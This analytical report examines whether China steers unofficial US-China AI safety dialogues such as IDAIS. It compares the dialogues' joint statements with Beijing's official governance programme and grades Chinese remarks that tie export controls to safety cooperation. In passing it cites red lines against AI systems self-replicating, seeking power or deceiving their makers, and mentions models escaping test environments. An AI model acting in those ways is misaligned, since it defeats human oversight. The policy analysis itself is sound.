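# State steering of AI safety dialogues and the question of Chinese united front work

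## What are unofficial AI safety dialogues, and what would it mean for a state to steer one?

An AI safety dialogue is an unofficial meeting at which Chinese and foreign experts discuss severe risks from advanced AI, such as people losing control of a system or terrorists using one to develop a weapon. Most participants are computer scientists, policy scholars or former officials. They have no mandate to negotiate, and nothing they sign binds a government. Even so, since 2023 they have issued joint statements in English and Chinese advising governments on how to regulate the most capable systems.

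Some Western critics suspect the Chinese state of using these meetings to spread its positions, such as the principles in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 or its opposition to American limits on chip sales. Some go further and speak of united front work, the Chinese Communist Party's practice of winning over, organising or neutralising people and groups outside the Party. These suspicions are hard to assess without knowing how the meetings work and what would count as interference in them.

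Diplomats call this kind of meeting a Track II dialogue. The participants come from different countries and discuss policy without formally representing their governments. Track I is ordinary diplomacy, and "Track 1.5" usually means a mixed meeting that serving officials attend in a private capacity. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War met this way at the Pugwash conferences from 1957, before the American diplomat Joseph Montville brought the term "Track II" into use in 1981. Governments like the arrangement because it is deniable. A retired vice-minister can suggest an idea that a serving one cannot, and if the other side dislikes it, no government has made an offer. Deniability also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whose idea it was.

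### How a dialogue runs

The best-known series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a partner in that first meeting, described it in a press release, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), which shows most of the stages.

A dialogue starts with invitations. Four scientists convened the meeting, two from each side: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Zhang is a former president of the internet company Baidu. An invitation from a famous colleague carries more weight than one from a think tank, and it lets a participant describe the trip as science.

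Foundations usually pay for the flights, rooms and interpreters in Track II dialogues, though governments sometimes do. The partners at Ditchley were Russell's Berkeley centre, the Ditchley Foundation and FAR.AI, a non-profit research group. The series now belongs to the Safe AI Forum, whose founders, Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, helped develop the first meeting. According to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, the Forum started as a fiscally sponsored project, an arrangement in which an established charity handles the money of a venture that is not itself a legal entity. It became independent in the second half of 2024.

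The discussion is closed. Many Track II meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but may not reveal who said it. Drafting is also private. Usually someone brings a text, the participants argue over it, and they keep only what every signatory is willing to sign. Organisers then choose when to publish the statement. The Ditchley group released its statement on 31 October 2023, the day before the first intergovernmental AI Safety Summit opened in Britain. It listed 19 signatories and gave the posts of nearly all of them. One stated aim of the meeting was to inform talks between governments.

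Three more meetings followed in much the same format, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024, and in Shanghai in July 2025.

A few Chinese institutions appear repeatedly in IDAIS and similar meetings. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, led by the public policy scholar Xue Lan, studies international rules for AI. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy is a foreign policy institute long associated with Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who signed the Ditchley statement, heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which does both technical and policy research. Concordia AI is a Beijing social enterprise that advises on AI safety and reports on the Chinese debate in English. Tsinghua and the Beijing Institute also take part in the China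 AI Safety and Development Association, which represents Chinese institutions in dealings with AI safety institutes abroad.

Many of these people are state-linked participants, meaning that they have a post, an advisory role or funding from a state. The label fits almost any senior academic in China, because the country's leading universities are public. It also fits some Westerners, including one signatory at Ditchley who had run the British government's Office for AI. A link of this kind is a reason to ask whether someone acts on instructions, but it is not enough to show that they do.

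### The official talks

Unofficial dialogues exist largely to inform official ones, and for a long time there was little official dialogue between Washington and Beijing to inform. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) covers the first two entries below, and news reports cover the rest.

- May 2024: officials of the two governments met in Geneva to discuss AI. Later that year the two sides agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. They then held no formal discussion of AI risks for two years.
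- 13–15 May 2026: at a summit in Beijing, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.
- 20 September 2026: US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng took up AI in New York, in the course of trade talks. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported.
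- 25–26 September 2026: at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a standing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. The White House named it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and discussed AI.

It is unconfirmed whether the dialogue held its November session. On 10 November Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as upcoming and noted that neither government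 had said who would staff the incident channel. The accounts of Shenzhen describe what the two presidents said to each other and mention no separate session. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Two IDAIS meetings, in Venice and Shanghai, took place during the two-year gap in official talks. Scientists' meetings were then one of the few places where Chinese and American experts could work on these risks together, which made them more useful to both governments and more worth influencing.

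### What counts as steering

Steering is a deliberate effort, on behalf of a state, to make a dialogue's agenda, text or publicity serve that state's position. This definition excludes many things that look suspicious. For example, a joint statement is not steered merely because it pleases Beijing or Washington.

An example shows how hard it is to apply. In May 2026 Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University in Shanghai, published an article on AI relations between China and the United States, which Concordia AI summarised. She warned against making AI security an "all-purpose justification for securitizing civilian AI", that is, for treating ordinary technology as a threat that warrants exceptional measures. She added that China would not accept a passive role in risk assessments that the United States alone had defined. Chinese diplomats make similar arguments. Concordia AI presents her article as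 an expert's opinion, not government policy, and nothing in the article suggests otherwise. But if a scholar made the same points in a closed session, there could be four quite different explanations.

The scholar may sincerely agree with the official line, in which case this is not steering. Many people outside China object to American technology controls, and an opinion is not propaganda just because a government shares it.

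Or the scholar cannot safely contradict the official line. A professor at a state university who attacked national policy in front of foreigners might risk losing a post, a grant or permission to travel. This can be true even if no official gave an instruction or knew about the meeting. Under a strict definition this is not steering either, because the pressure applies to all speech and nobody aimed it at the dialogue. But it can have the same effect on the joint text, and an organiser has as much reason to worry about it.

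In the third case, an official has asked the scholar to promote the line. This is the clearest form of steering but also the hardest to prove, because outsiders almost never see the evidence, which would be a briefing beforehand or a report afterwards.

In the fourth case, a state steers the publicity after the dialogue ends. Its officials exploit an honest statement by quoting one sentence and omitting the next, or by presenting the consensus as support for a policy the scientists never discussed. Every participant, including the Chinese ones, may be innocent of this.

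In practice the cases overlap. A ministry can steer a meeting by approving travel only for people who already agree with its position, even if each of them speaks sincerely.

Even the direction of influence is hard to determine. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, called in May 2026 for narrow cooperation with the United States, including a way to communicate about AI incidents. Four months later, the two governments agreed to create one. Scholars like her may have persuaded officials, officials may have already wanted the channel and the scholars knew it, or the idea may have been circulating on both sides. The published record is consistent with all three explanations.

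### Where steering can enter

Whichever case applies, a state can influence five aspects of the dialogue: who attends, what is on the agenda, how the text is worded, what it leaves out, and how others publicise it afterwards.

Attendance matters most when the group is small. Four of the 19 people who signed at Ditchley listed posts at Chinese institutions, and two of those four were conveners. If officials had kept two or three of these four at home, the meeting could no longer have been presented as representing scientists from both countries. An organiser who knows this has a motive to keep the Chinese government content, whether or not it has asked for anything.

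An agenda can favour a state by what it leaves out, even if no item on it is false or partisan. After the May 2026 summit, Bessent described the coming official talks as a way to keep powerful models from non-state actors. That danger is real, and it is also easy for both governments to discuss because it leaves aside what each of them does with AI. A scientists' dialogue that covered only terrorists and runaway systems would also leave aside the two states' own uses of AI.

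Wording is a special problem in a bilingual text. The English version of the Ditchley statement calls for auditors to examine "information security and model safety", but the Chinese version uses one word, *anquan*, for both "security" and "safety". The English also says that developers "should" satisfy regulators that their systems will not cross certain red lines, while the Chinese says that they "must" prove this to obtain the regulators' approval. This difference looks like a translator's choice, and if anything the Chinese wording demands more of Chinese companies. But it shows how much two versions can differ in a text that nobody has accused of being doctored, and why a critic who reads only the English may miss a change or suspect one that was never made.

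A topic's absence from a dialogue's statement is weaker evidence of state steering than it first appears. The Ditchley statement doesn't mention export controls, military AI or state surveillance. Omitting export controls suits Washington and omitting state surveillance suits Beijing, but scientists who had three days and wanted a short text might have left out all three topics anyway.

The U.S. and Chinese governments have publicized their own AI agreements in different terms. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares their September announcements. The American text refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese text to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", although the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Their accounts differed again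 in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that AI must always remain under human control and does not mention the military. Either government could likewise publish its own version of a page of text by scientists, who have no press office to respond with.

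### The concern at its strongest

*Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024), an article from Chatham House, the London institute of international affairs, warns that policymakers may "co-opt, re-frame or even blame" supposedly independent experts when that suits their political ends. The warning is about governments in general, not China in particular. The article argues for more meetings between scientists and counts the Beijing dialogue of March 2024 as a success. Scientists can take some of the politics out of a dispute because people believe they stand outside it, and their conclusions matter only once officials take them up. The article values such meetings for this reason, which also gives governments a reason to try to control them.

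The argument applies to China even if there are no agents or secret instructions. An American professor can safely sign a statement that criticises American policy, but a Chinese professor can't safely sign one that criticises Beijing. Because a joint statement contains only what everyone can sign, drafting removes criticism of Beijing and leaves in criticism of Washington. Over several meetings, the published consensus comes to lean towards Beijing, even if every participant is honest. State media then need only quote it alongside the names of the Turing Award winners who signed it. Because the sessions are closed, outsiders don't learn which sentences were cut from the draft.

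Most of this is the second case, speech under constraint, and becomes steering only when the state exploits the result. It also rests on the assumption that the scientists would otherwise have criticized governments. If they intend to write only about audits, red lines and research budgets, the drafting has little criticism to remove.

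## Do the dialogues' joint statements repeat China's official positions?

The scientists' joint statements can be compared with China's official programme for governing AI, because both are public. If state-linked participants have been writing the programme into the statements, some of its demands should appear in them.

### China's official programme

The programme begins with China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a preamble and eleven proposals that the ministry put online on 20 October 2023. Few governments would object to most of the proposals, which cover subjects such as privacy, discrimination, ethical review and the misuse of AI by terrorists. Five demands are more distinctive, and each reflects either China's dispute with the United States over technology or its wish to speak for developing countries. The ministry's *Global AI Governance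 Action Plan* (2025), released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, keeps some of the five and drops others.

| Demand | Initiative, October 2023 | Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A central role for the UN | Talks under the UN to "establish an international institution to govern AI" | The UN as "the main channel" |
| Equal rights to develop AI | "equal rights to develop and use AI" for all countries | No such phrase, but help for the Global South in "truly accessing and utilizing AI" |
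| Capacity building for poorer countries | Aid to "bridge the gap in AI and its governance capacity" | "high on the agenda of global AI governance" |
| No exclusive groups | Opposes "exclusive groups to obstruct other countries" | Absent |
| No monopolies or coercion | Opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" | Absent, but a call to "reduce and remove technology barriers" |

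"Capacity building" is UN language for training people and supplying equipment and expertise so that poorer countries can build and regulate AI themselves. "Unilateral coercive measures" is the usual Chinese term for sanctions and trade restrictions that one state imposes without UN backing. The Initiative names no country, but the phrase appears in a sentence about the "global AI supply chain", so it probably refers to American export controls. "Exclusive groups" would cover clubs of rich democracies such as the G7.

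The 2025 plan omits the two sharpest demands. China was recruiting other governments at the time, with Premier Li Qiang using the same conference to propose a new international organisation, and a document meant for many governments is a poor place to attack one of them. The policy need not have changed, since "technology barriers" can be a politer term for the same chip controls. A statement steered towards the official line might therefore contain none of the 2023 phrases and just express regret about barriers to technology and recommend the UN.

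Both documents also cover safety, so it is harder to tell where China's official position ends. In the Initiative, China called for AI that "always remains under human control" and proposed testing systems according to their level of risk. The 2025 plan adds sharing information about risks, emergency response and "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", through which countries would accept each other's test results. Neither document mentions existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) or sets a limit that no AI system may cross.

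Chinese ministries added two more plans, one of them on ethics, at the next conference on 17 July 2026. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, issued the second with other departments. That plan covers eight areas, such as data, computing power and open-source development, and includes a promise to help close the "global intelligence divide", according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

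President Xi's language has moved closer to that of the scientists. At the 2026 conference he spoke of measures to "forestall loss of control" and called for early warning and emergency response systems. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects these and similar remarks. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that campaigns for an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence and so has a reason to pick out encouraging remarks. Still, after Xi's remark, a statement warning of loss of control would no longer go beyond what Beijing has said in public, so a fair comparison has to use the official position at the time the scientists signed.

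### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed the agreement founding the organisation that Li proposed in 2025. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. A Council will take decisions and a Secretariat will carry them out, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. SESEC lists 37 members, most of them in Asia, Africa and Latin America and none in the G7 or the European Union.

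By November the organisation had 38 founding members. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, making China the first founding member to do so. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) described the organisation as still preparing to become fully operational.

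The organisation's first priority is capacity building, and it will also match countries that want AI with those that can supply it. Both follow directly from the Initiative. The organisation fits less well with the demand for a central UN role. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), drawing on the Chinese magazine Caixin, called it a push to shape technology governance "outside the United Nations system". China says the organisation will support the UN, and SESEC lists this as the organisation's third priority. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of the Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, had good reason to choose that phrase from his speech.

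China evidently wants the UN to be central when the alternative is a Western group, but is willing to work outside the UN when China is the host. A scientist who recommended a UN body in 2026 would therefore be repeating only part of Beijing's position. Endorsing the Shanghai organisation by name would be much stronger evidence of alignment with Beijing, because hardly anyone outside the member governments has a reason to do so unprompted.

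### What the scientists signed

IDAIS has issued five statements. The first four came from meetings at Ditchley Park, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The fifth came from a meeting at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, according to *防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a notice from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). The Safe AI Forum organised the meeting with the Martin AI Governance Initiative, an Oxford University research group.

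Each statement has a different subject. At Ditchley the signatories called for mandatory registration of advanced models, third-party audits and procedures for immediately shutting down unsafe systems (IDAIS 2023). In Beijing they drew up five "red lines". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* reports that under these, no AI system should copy or improve itself without human involvement, seek power, help to develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or deceive its makers. The Venice statement covers emergency plans and ways to check developers' safety claims. The Shanghai statement, which Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* calls the "Shanghai Consensus", covers AI systems that deceive the people who control them. The London statement covers cyberattacks and biological weapons. IDAIS's *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the organisers' website, summarises the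 first four statements, and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises the fifth.

| Statement | Overlap with the official programme | Which of the five demands are absent | Requests beyond the official programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley, October 2023 | "capacity building", as a means of managing risk | The other four | Registration of powerful models, outside audits, shutdown procedures, a third of AI research spending for safety |
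| Beijing, March 2024 | A general wish to share AI's benefits widely | All five | Five red lines, registration of large training runs, the same third for safety |
| Venice, September 2024 | The phrase "global public good", for AI safety | All five | Research on verification, "conditioning access to markets" on meeting global standards |
| Shanghai, July 2025, as IDAIS summarises it | Human control of AI | All five | "Global Verifiable Red Lines", compulsory safety evaluations, a body to coordinate verification |
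| London, April 2026, as Tsinghua University summarises it | Misuse of AI by non-state actors | All five | Coordinated defence against AI-enabled attacks, stronger safeguards on frontier models |

None of these texts contains Beijing's complaints about exclusive groups, monopolies or coercive measures. The signatories also did not ask for a UN institution, although several of their proposals need an international body and the UN would have been an easy one to name. At Ditchley they wrote only of an "international coordination process for advanced AI", according to the text published by the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The Initiative was then eleven days old, so the statement would have been an excellent opportunity for a state that wanted famous foreigners to echo its new programme.

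The overlaps are weak, and two of them are even weaker on a closer reading. The Venice signatories called AI safety a "global public good", meaning something that benefits every country but that no single country has enough reason to pay for. The 2025 Action Plan uses a similar phrase, "an international public good", but applies it to AI itself. Calling AI a public good implies that a country refusing to sell advanced chips is withholding something that belongs to everyone, while calling AI safety one implies only that countries should share their safety research. The Venice statement also came ten months before the plan, so its signatories cannot have taken the phrase from it.

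Anyone looking for echoes of China's positions can easily find them, as a sentence from Ditchley shows. The signatories said that governments, "especially of leading AI nations", have a duty to prevent the worst outcomes and "rein in reckless competition". In the Initiative, China asks "all countries, especially major countries" to be prudent about military AI. The wording is similar, but the Ditchley sentence is about advanced AI in general, and its duty falls on China as much as on the United States.

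The London statement comes closest in substance to China's official line. Its main warning, in Tsinghua's summary, is that within a year people with very little technical skill will have some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states have now. China named terrorists and organised criminals as a danger in 2023. But the US government also prefers to discuss that danger, so the overlap is weak evidence that Beijing steered the statement. The signatories also mentioned the possible loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems.

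State steering can also enter through publicity, and Tsinghua, a state university, publicised the scientists' text. Its announcement doesn't mention the Initiative, the UN or the organisation that China had by then been promoting for ten months. The warning about non-state actors is much the same in the institute's Chinese notice as in the university's English one.

### Where the statements go further than Beijing

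Some of the scientists' requests fit poorly with China's support for open-source AI. The Initiative calls for making AI technologies available to the public "under open-source terms", and the Action Plan devotes one of its points to open-source communities. The Ditchley signatories wanted mandatory registration to cover open-source copies of powerful models too. Shutdown would be even harder to apply to open models, because a developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

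The Venice statement proposes that countries agree on safety standards, which they could enforce by "conditioning access to markets on compliance", according to the text reprinted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The signatories in Beijing had proposed much the same six months earlier. The measure would be a trade barrier against countries that fall short, though a collective one rather than the "unilateral" coercion that China objects to. China asks other countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers", so it is not the obvious source of this proposal.

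The joint statements also differ from China's position on verification, though the two can look similar. In 2025 China proposed mutual recognition, under which one country trusts and accepts another's test results. Verification is a way to find out whether those results are true when that trust is missing. The signatories of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, the Venice text, wanted research into methods that could test claims by developers and possibly by states.

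IDAIS's Beijing statement, *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, used stronger language about risk than official Chinese documents of the time. It referred to "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity", while the official documents referred to "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges". Fu Ying, the former vice-minister, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua both signed the statement.

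A Chinese official could have accepted the scientists' call for registration in principle without much discomfort, because Chinese rules already required companies to file certain algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. From August 2023, the requirement extended to many generative AI services open to the public. Those rules mainly concern a service's possible effect on public opinion, whereas the scientists wanted registration to depend on a model's capabilities or the computing power used to train it, and to apply before release.

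None of this proves that the Chinese signatories acted independently. Signing a set of red lines may also be a deniable way to find out how foreigners respond. According to the organisers, Chinese officials who met the scientists on the second day in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement. The Action Plan, which came sixteen months later, contains no red lines. The officials may have liked the idea but failed to get it adopted, or they may just have been polite.

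The requests that go beyond China's official programme might serve Beijing's interests even better than the programme does. American companies led the field when the scientists wrote most of these texts, and strict limits on the most advanced systems would hold back the leader more than the follower. But the limits would also bind Chinese developers, and the ideas have a traceable origin outside the Chinese government. Bengio, Hinton, Yao and others asked for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which they posted in the same month as the Ditchley statement. Seven months earlier, Bengio and Russell had signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems.

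### How much weight the comparison can bear

A phrase shared with China's official positions is evidence of steering only if the signatories would have been unlikely to write it without steering. "Unilateral coercive measures" would clearly count, because few computer scientists use the expression. Most of Beijing's five demands fall somewhere between that and "international cooperation", which would not count.

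The demand for a UN role is close to the weak end. The UN's advisory body on AI argued for global governance in its final report, *治理人工智能，助力造福人类* (2024, published in English as *Governing AI for Humanity*). The body's members served in a personal capacity, and the report represents the consensus of a majority of them. This support is not perfectly independent, because a UN body has an interest in a larger role for the UN, and Yi Zeng, who signed three of the IDAIS statements, was a member. Scientists have also asked for international bodies without mentioning the UN. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which has 420 signatories, proposed one that would set standards "for the public good" and record cases in which AI models escape their test environments.

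The statements' treatment of capacity building is slightly more informative. Before the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2026, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. A scientists' statement that put capacity building first would therefore look more like a government's text than a scientists' one, though not necessarily like China's. The IDAIS statements put safety first, as most of the non-government groups did. The Ditchley statement gives capacity building two words, and later statements don't mention it.

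These markers do appear when Chinese officials direct the drafting. The July 2026 ethics plan, which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guided, could easily have left out geopolitics. Yet it takes two UN agreements as its framework and calls for capacity building and for countries to develop approaches suited to their own circumstances, according to CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026). The method can therefore detect the official programme where it is present, which makes its absence from the IDAIS texts informative.

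Where the meetings were held seems to have made no difference either. Two of the five took place in China, and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory was a partner in one of them. The statements from Beijing and Shanghai contain the red lines, and the only one of the Chinese government's five demands to appear in any statement is in the one from an English country house. If hosts could shape the text, the two statements from China should have been the closest to the official line. Five statements are too few to establish a pattern, and many of the same people signed several of them, but a strong host effect should have been visible even in five.

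The comparison is much less able to detect what someone took out of the texts than what a state might have put in. No IDAIS statement discusses censorship or state surveillance, or takes a side on export controls, although some statements elsewhere tie cooperation to chip controls. Participants may have left these subjects out to reach agreement, or the subjects may never have come up. The open letter of October 2026 offers a rough check, since its signatories had no joint text to negotiate with Chinese institutions. Its three recommendations cover isolating dangerous models, setting standards and reporting incidents, and they leave out the same political subjects. Apparently, scientists who write about technical safety tend to omit these subjects even without such negotiations. However, the letter has a narrower topic than any IDAIS statement, and a text on global governance has more reason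 to mention what governments do with AI.

Successive drafts would help to settle the matter, but the organisers publish only the finished statements.

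## Is cooperation on AI safety being tied to the lifting of export controls?

No IDAIS statement takes a side on American export controls, but Chinese officials and scholars often bring them up elsewhere, sometimes in the same speech as AI safety. Critics suspect Beijing of offering to cooperate on safety if Washington lets it buy chips, a tactic diplomats call linkage.

### What the controls cover

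In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it has changed the rules several times since. It has licensed some chips for sale to China, but they still weren't shipping in mid-September 2026, according to Stan (2026), *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

The newest rule, dated 16 November 2026, covers data centres outside China. A Chinese company that can't buy the best chips can still rent time on them in a country such as Malaysia and train its models there. The Korea Times reported in *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) that companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil must now apply for American licences for advanced chips, because Washington sees a high risk that the chips will be diverted to China. The administration exempted systems used by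 online retailers and social media companies, and it repealed a global licensing rule from the Biden era. Wang (2026) writes in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has wide discretion to decide which buyers need extra safeguards.

Beijing sees the controls as an attempt to hold back China's development. Wu Xinbo, an international relations scholar at Fudan University, called them "unreasonable and ineffective" in an interview translated in The East is Read's *Wu Xinbo on Trumps's China visit* (2026). A policy with no effect would hardly draw so much protest, so the controls probably cause Chinese companies delays and extra expense without stopping them. The November rule will hurt Chinese companies that train their models abroad, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026).

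### Complaint, priority and condition

A speaker can raise the export controls as a complaint, a priority or a condition, each more demanding than the last. Someone making a complaint says the controls damage trust and make cooperation harder. Someone who treats the controls as a priority wants governments to discuss them alongside safety. Someone who makes lifting them a condition refuses to cooperate on safety until they are gone. Washington can hold safety talks without responding to a complaint, but not without meeting a condition.

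The earliest relevant statement comes from China's official account of the Geneva talks of May 2024. *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), from CGTN, China's state broadcaster for foreign audiences, reports that the Chinese side "made clear its solemn position on the U.S. restrictions and repression". The statement included no demand, so it was a complaint rather than a condition for cooperation. The Americans also complained about China's "misuse of AI", according to *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024).

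The Chinese side may have gone further on export controls in the Geneva talks than in what it published afterwards. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, writes that Washington sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks while Beijing sent foreign policy experts "who were motivated to lift export controls". If he is right, the controls were a priority for Beijing at the talks. The list of delegations in the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) makes the contrast less sharp, because China's delegation also included its science and industry ministries and its internet regulator. The American delegation included the Commerce Department, which administers the controls, so the relevant officials were present if anyone wanted to argue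 about chips.

Singer adds that a "chips for safety" deal, meaning relief from the controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, "was rejected in 2024". He doesn't say who raised the idea.

Fu Ying, the former vice-minister, came closer to a demand in Paris on 10 February 2025. According to *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (Tsinghua CISS, 2025), an account from her own centre, she said American efforts to block China's technological progress were "poisoning the atmosphere for cooperation". She never mentioned chips, but she called geopolitical interference a "third level of concern" for AI safety, after the risks of today's applications and future systems. If interference is itself a safety problem, the export controls belong on the agenda of a safety meeting, so her complaint is close to a priority. In the centre's account, she also pleaded for respect for each side's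 "core interests and major concerns", a diplomatic formula that could easily cover chips. That formula is missing from the article she published eleven days later, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025).

Xue Lan's interview on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which CGTN published on 20 February 2025, does not even amount to a complaint in this sense. According to the one-paragraph summary in CGTN's *DeepSeek shows how innovation can outpace raw computing power, says expert* (2025), he argued that American chip limits were counterproductive because they had driven Chinese companies to innovate. The summary does not mention safety talks or trust. His argument even weakens the case for a trade, because a country that gains from an embargo has little reason to offer concessions to end it.

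Unlike a professor, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, speaks for his government. According to CGTN (2026), he said before the May 2026 summit that the world did not want an "iron curtain" in AI or "attempts at technological enclosure". *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026) reports that he used the phrase "iron curtain" again in an interview with *Newsweek* on 30 September, after the two governments had agreed on their incident channel. Both remarks are mild complaints, and in the second he cited the new channel as proof that the two countries could cooperate.

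The nearest thing to a request comes from Xiao Qian of Tsinghua. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026), published on 3 September, she wrote that progress would be easier if governments avoided new sanctions or technology restrictions "immediately preceding a dialogue". She was asking Washington to consider the timing of new restrictions, and did not ask it to lift existing controls. This goes further than a complaint, but she did not treat it as a priority. She also criticised Beijing for not having published an agenda for the talks, which she would be unlikely to do if she were only delivering its message.

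Other Chinese texts propose cooperation without mentioning chips. Three weeks after the Geneva talks, Xu Yanzi, at an American think tank, and Sun Chenghao, at Tsinghua, called for more scientists and company experts in unofficial meetings, partly to make the meetings less political (Xu and Sun, 2024, *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*). Sun's list of proposals before the May 2026 summit, as summarised in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, ranged from red lines for AI in nuclear command to the effects of AI on employment, and did not include export controls.

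Senior officials have done the same. In Xinhua's account, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for joint work on AI rules in October 2026 without raising chips. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes his ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, speaking a month earlier of relations based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Chinese diplomats use such phrases about almost everything, so "reciprocity" is weak evidence of a condition, and in the same answer Guo said that China was willing to keep talking.

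| Date | Speaker | Grade | Safety cooperation proposed in the same text |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Chinese government, on Geneva | Complaint | A global framework and standards for AI governance |
| June 2024 | Sun Chenghao, with Xu Yanzi | No linkage | Joint research on deepfakes and algorithmic bias |
| 10 February 2025 | Fu Ying | Complaint, close to priority | Joint development of AI safety with other countries |
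| 20 February 2025 | Xue Lan | Weaker than a complaint | None, as the subject was DeepSeek |
| May 2026 | Xie Feng | Complaint | A "race to the top", with more dialogue |
| 3 September 2026 | Xiao Qian | Between complaint and priority | A joint technical working group and emergency contact points |
| 28 September 2026 | Guo Jiakun | No linkage | Continued official dialogue |
| 30 September 2026 | Xie Feng | Complaint | Joint "guardrails and brakes" |
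| 23 October 2026 | Wang Yi | No linkage | Globally applicable rules and standards |

None of these statements makes cooperation on AI safety conditional on lifting export controls. That is weaker evidence against a link than it looks, because governments usually set their conditions in private, and a former vice-minister writing for foreigners has every reason to sound reasonable. Still, organisers of unofficial dialogues can use the statements as a baseline. A participant who complains about chip controls is repeating a common Chinese opinion, but one who refuses to sign a safety text unless it calls for their removal is asking for more than Beijing has asked for in public, and an organiser would want to know why.

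### Do the arguments for linkage hold up?

China might argue that it can't do its share of the safety work without the restricted chips. Some of that work does need a lot of computing power. For example, researchers have to train a very large model to find out whether a training method keeps one honest. A company that is short of chips will also probably prioritize its next product over its safety team.

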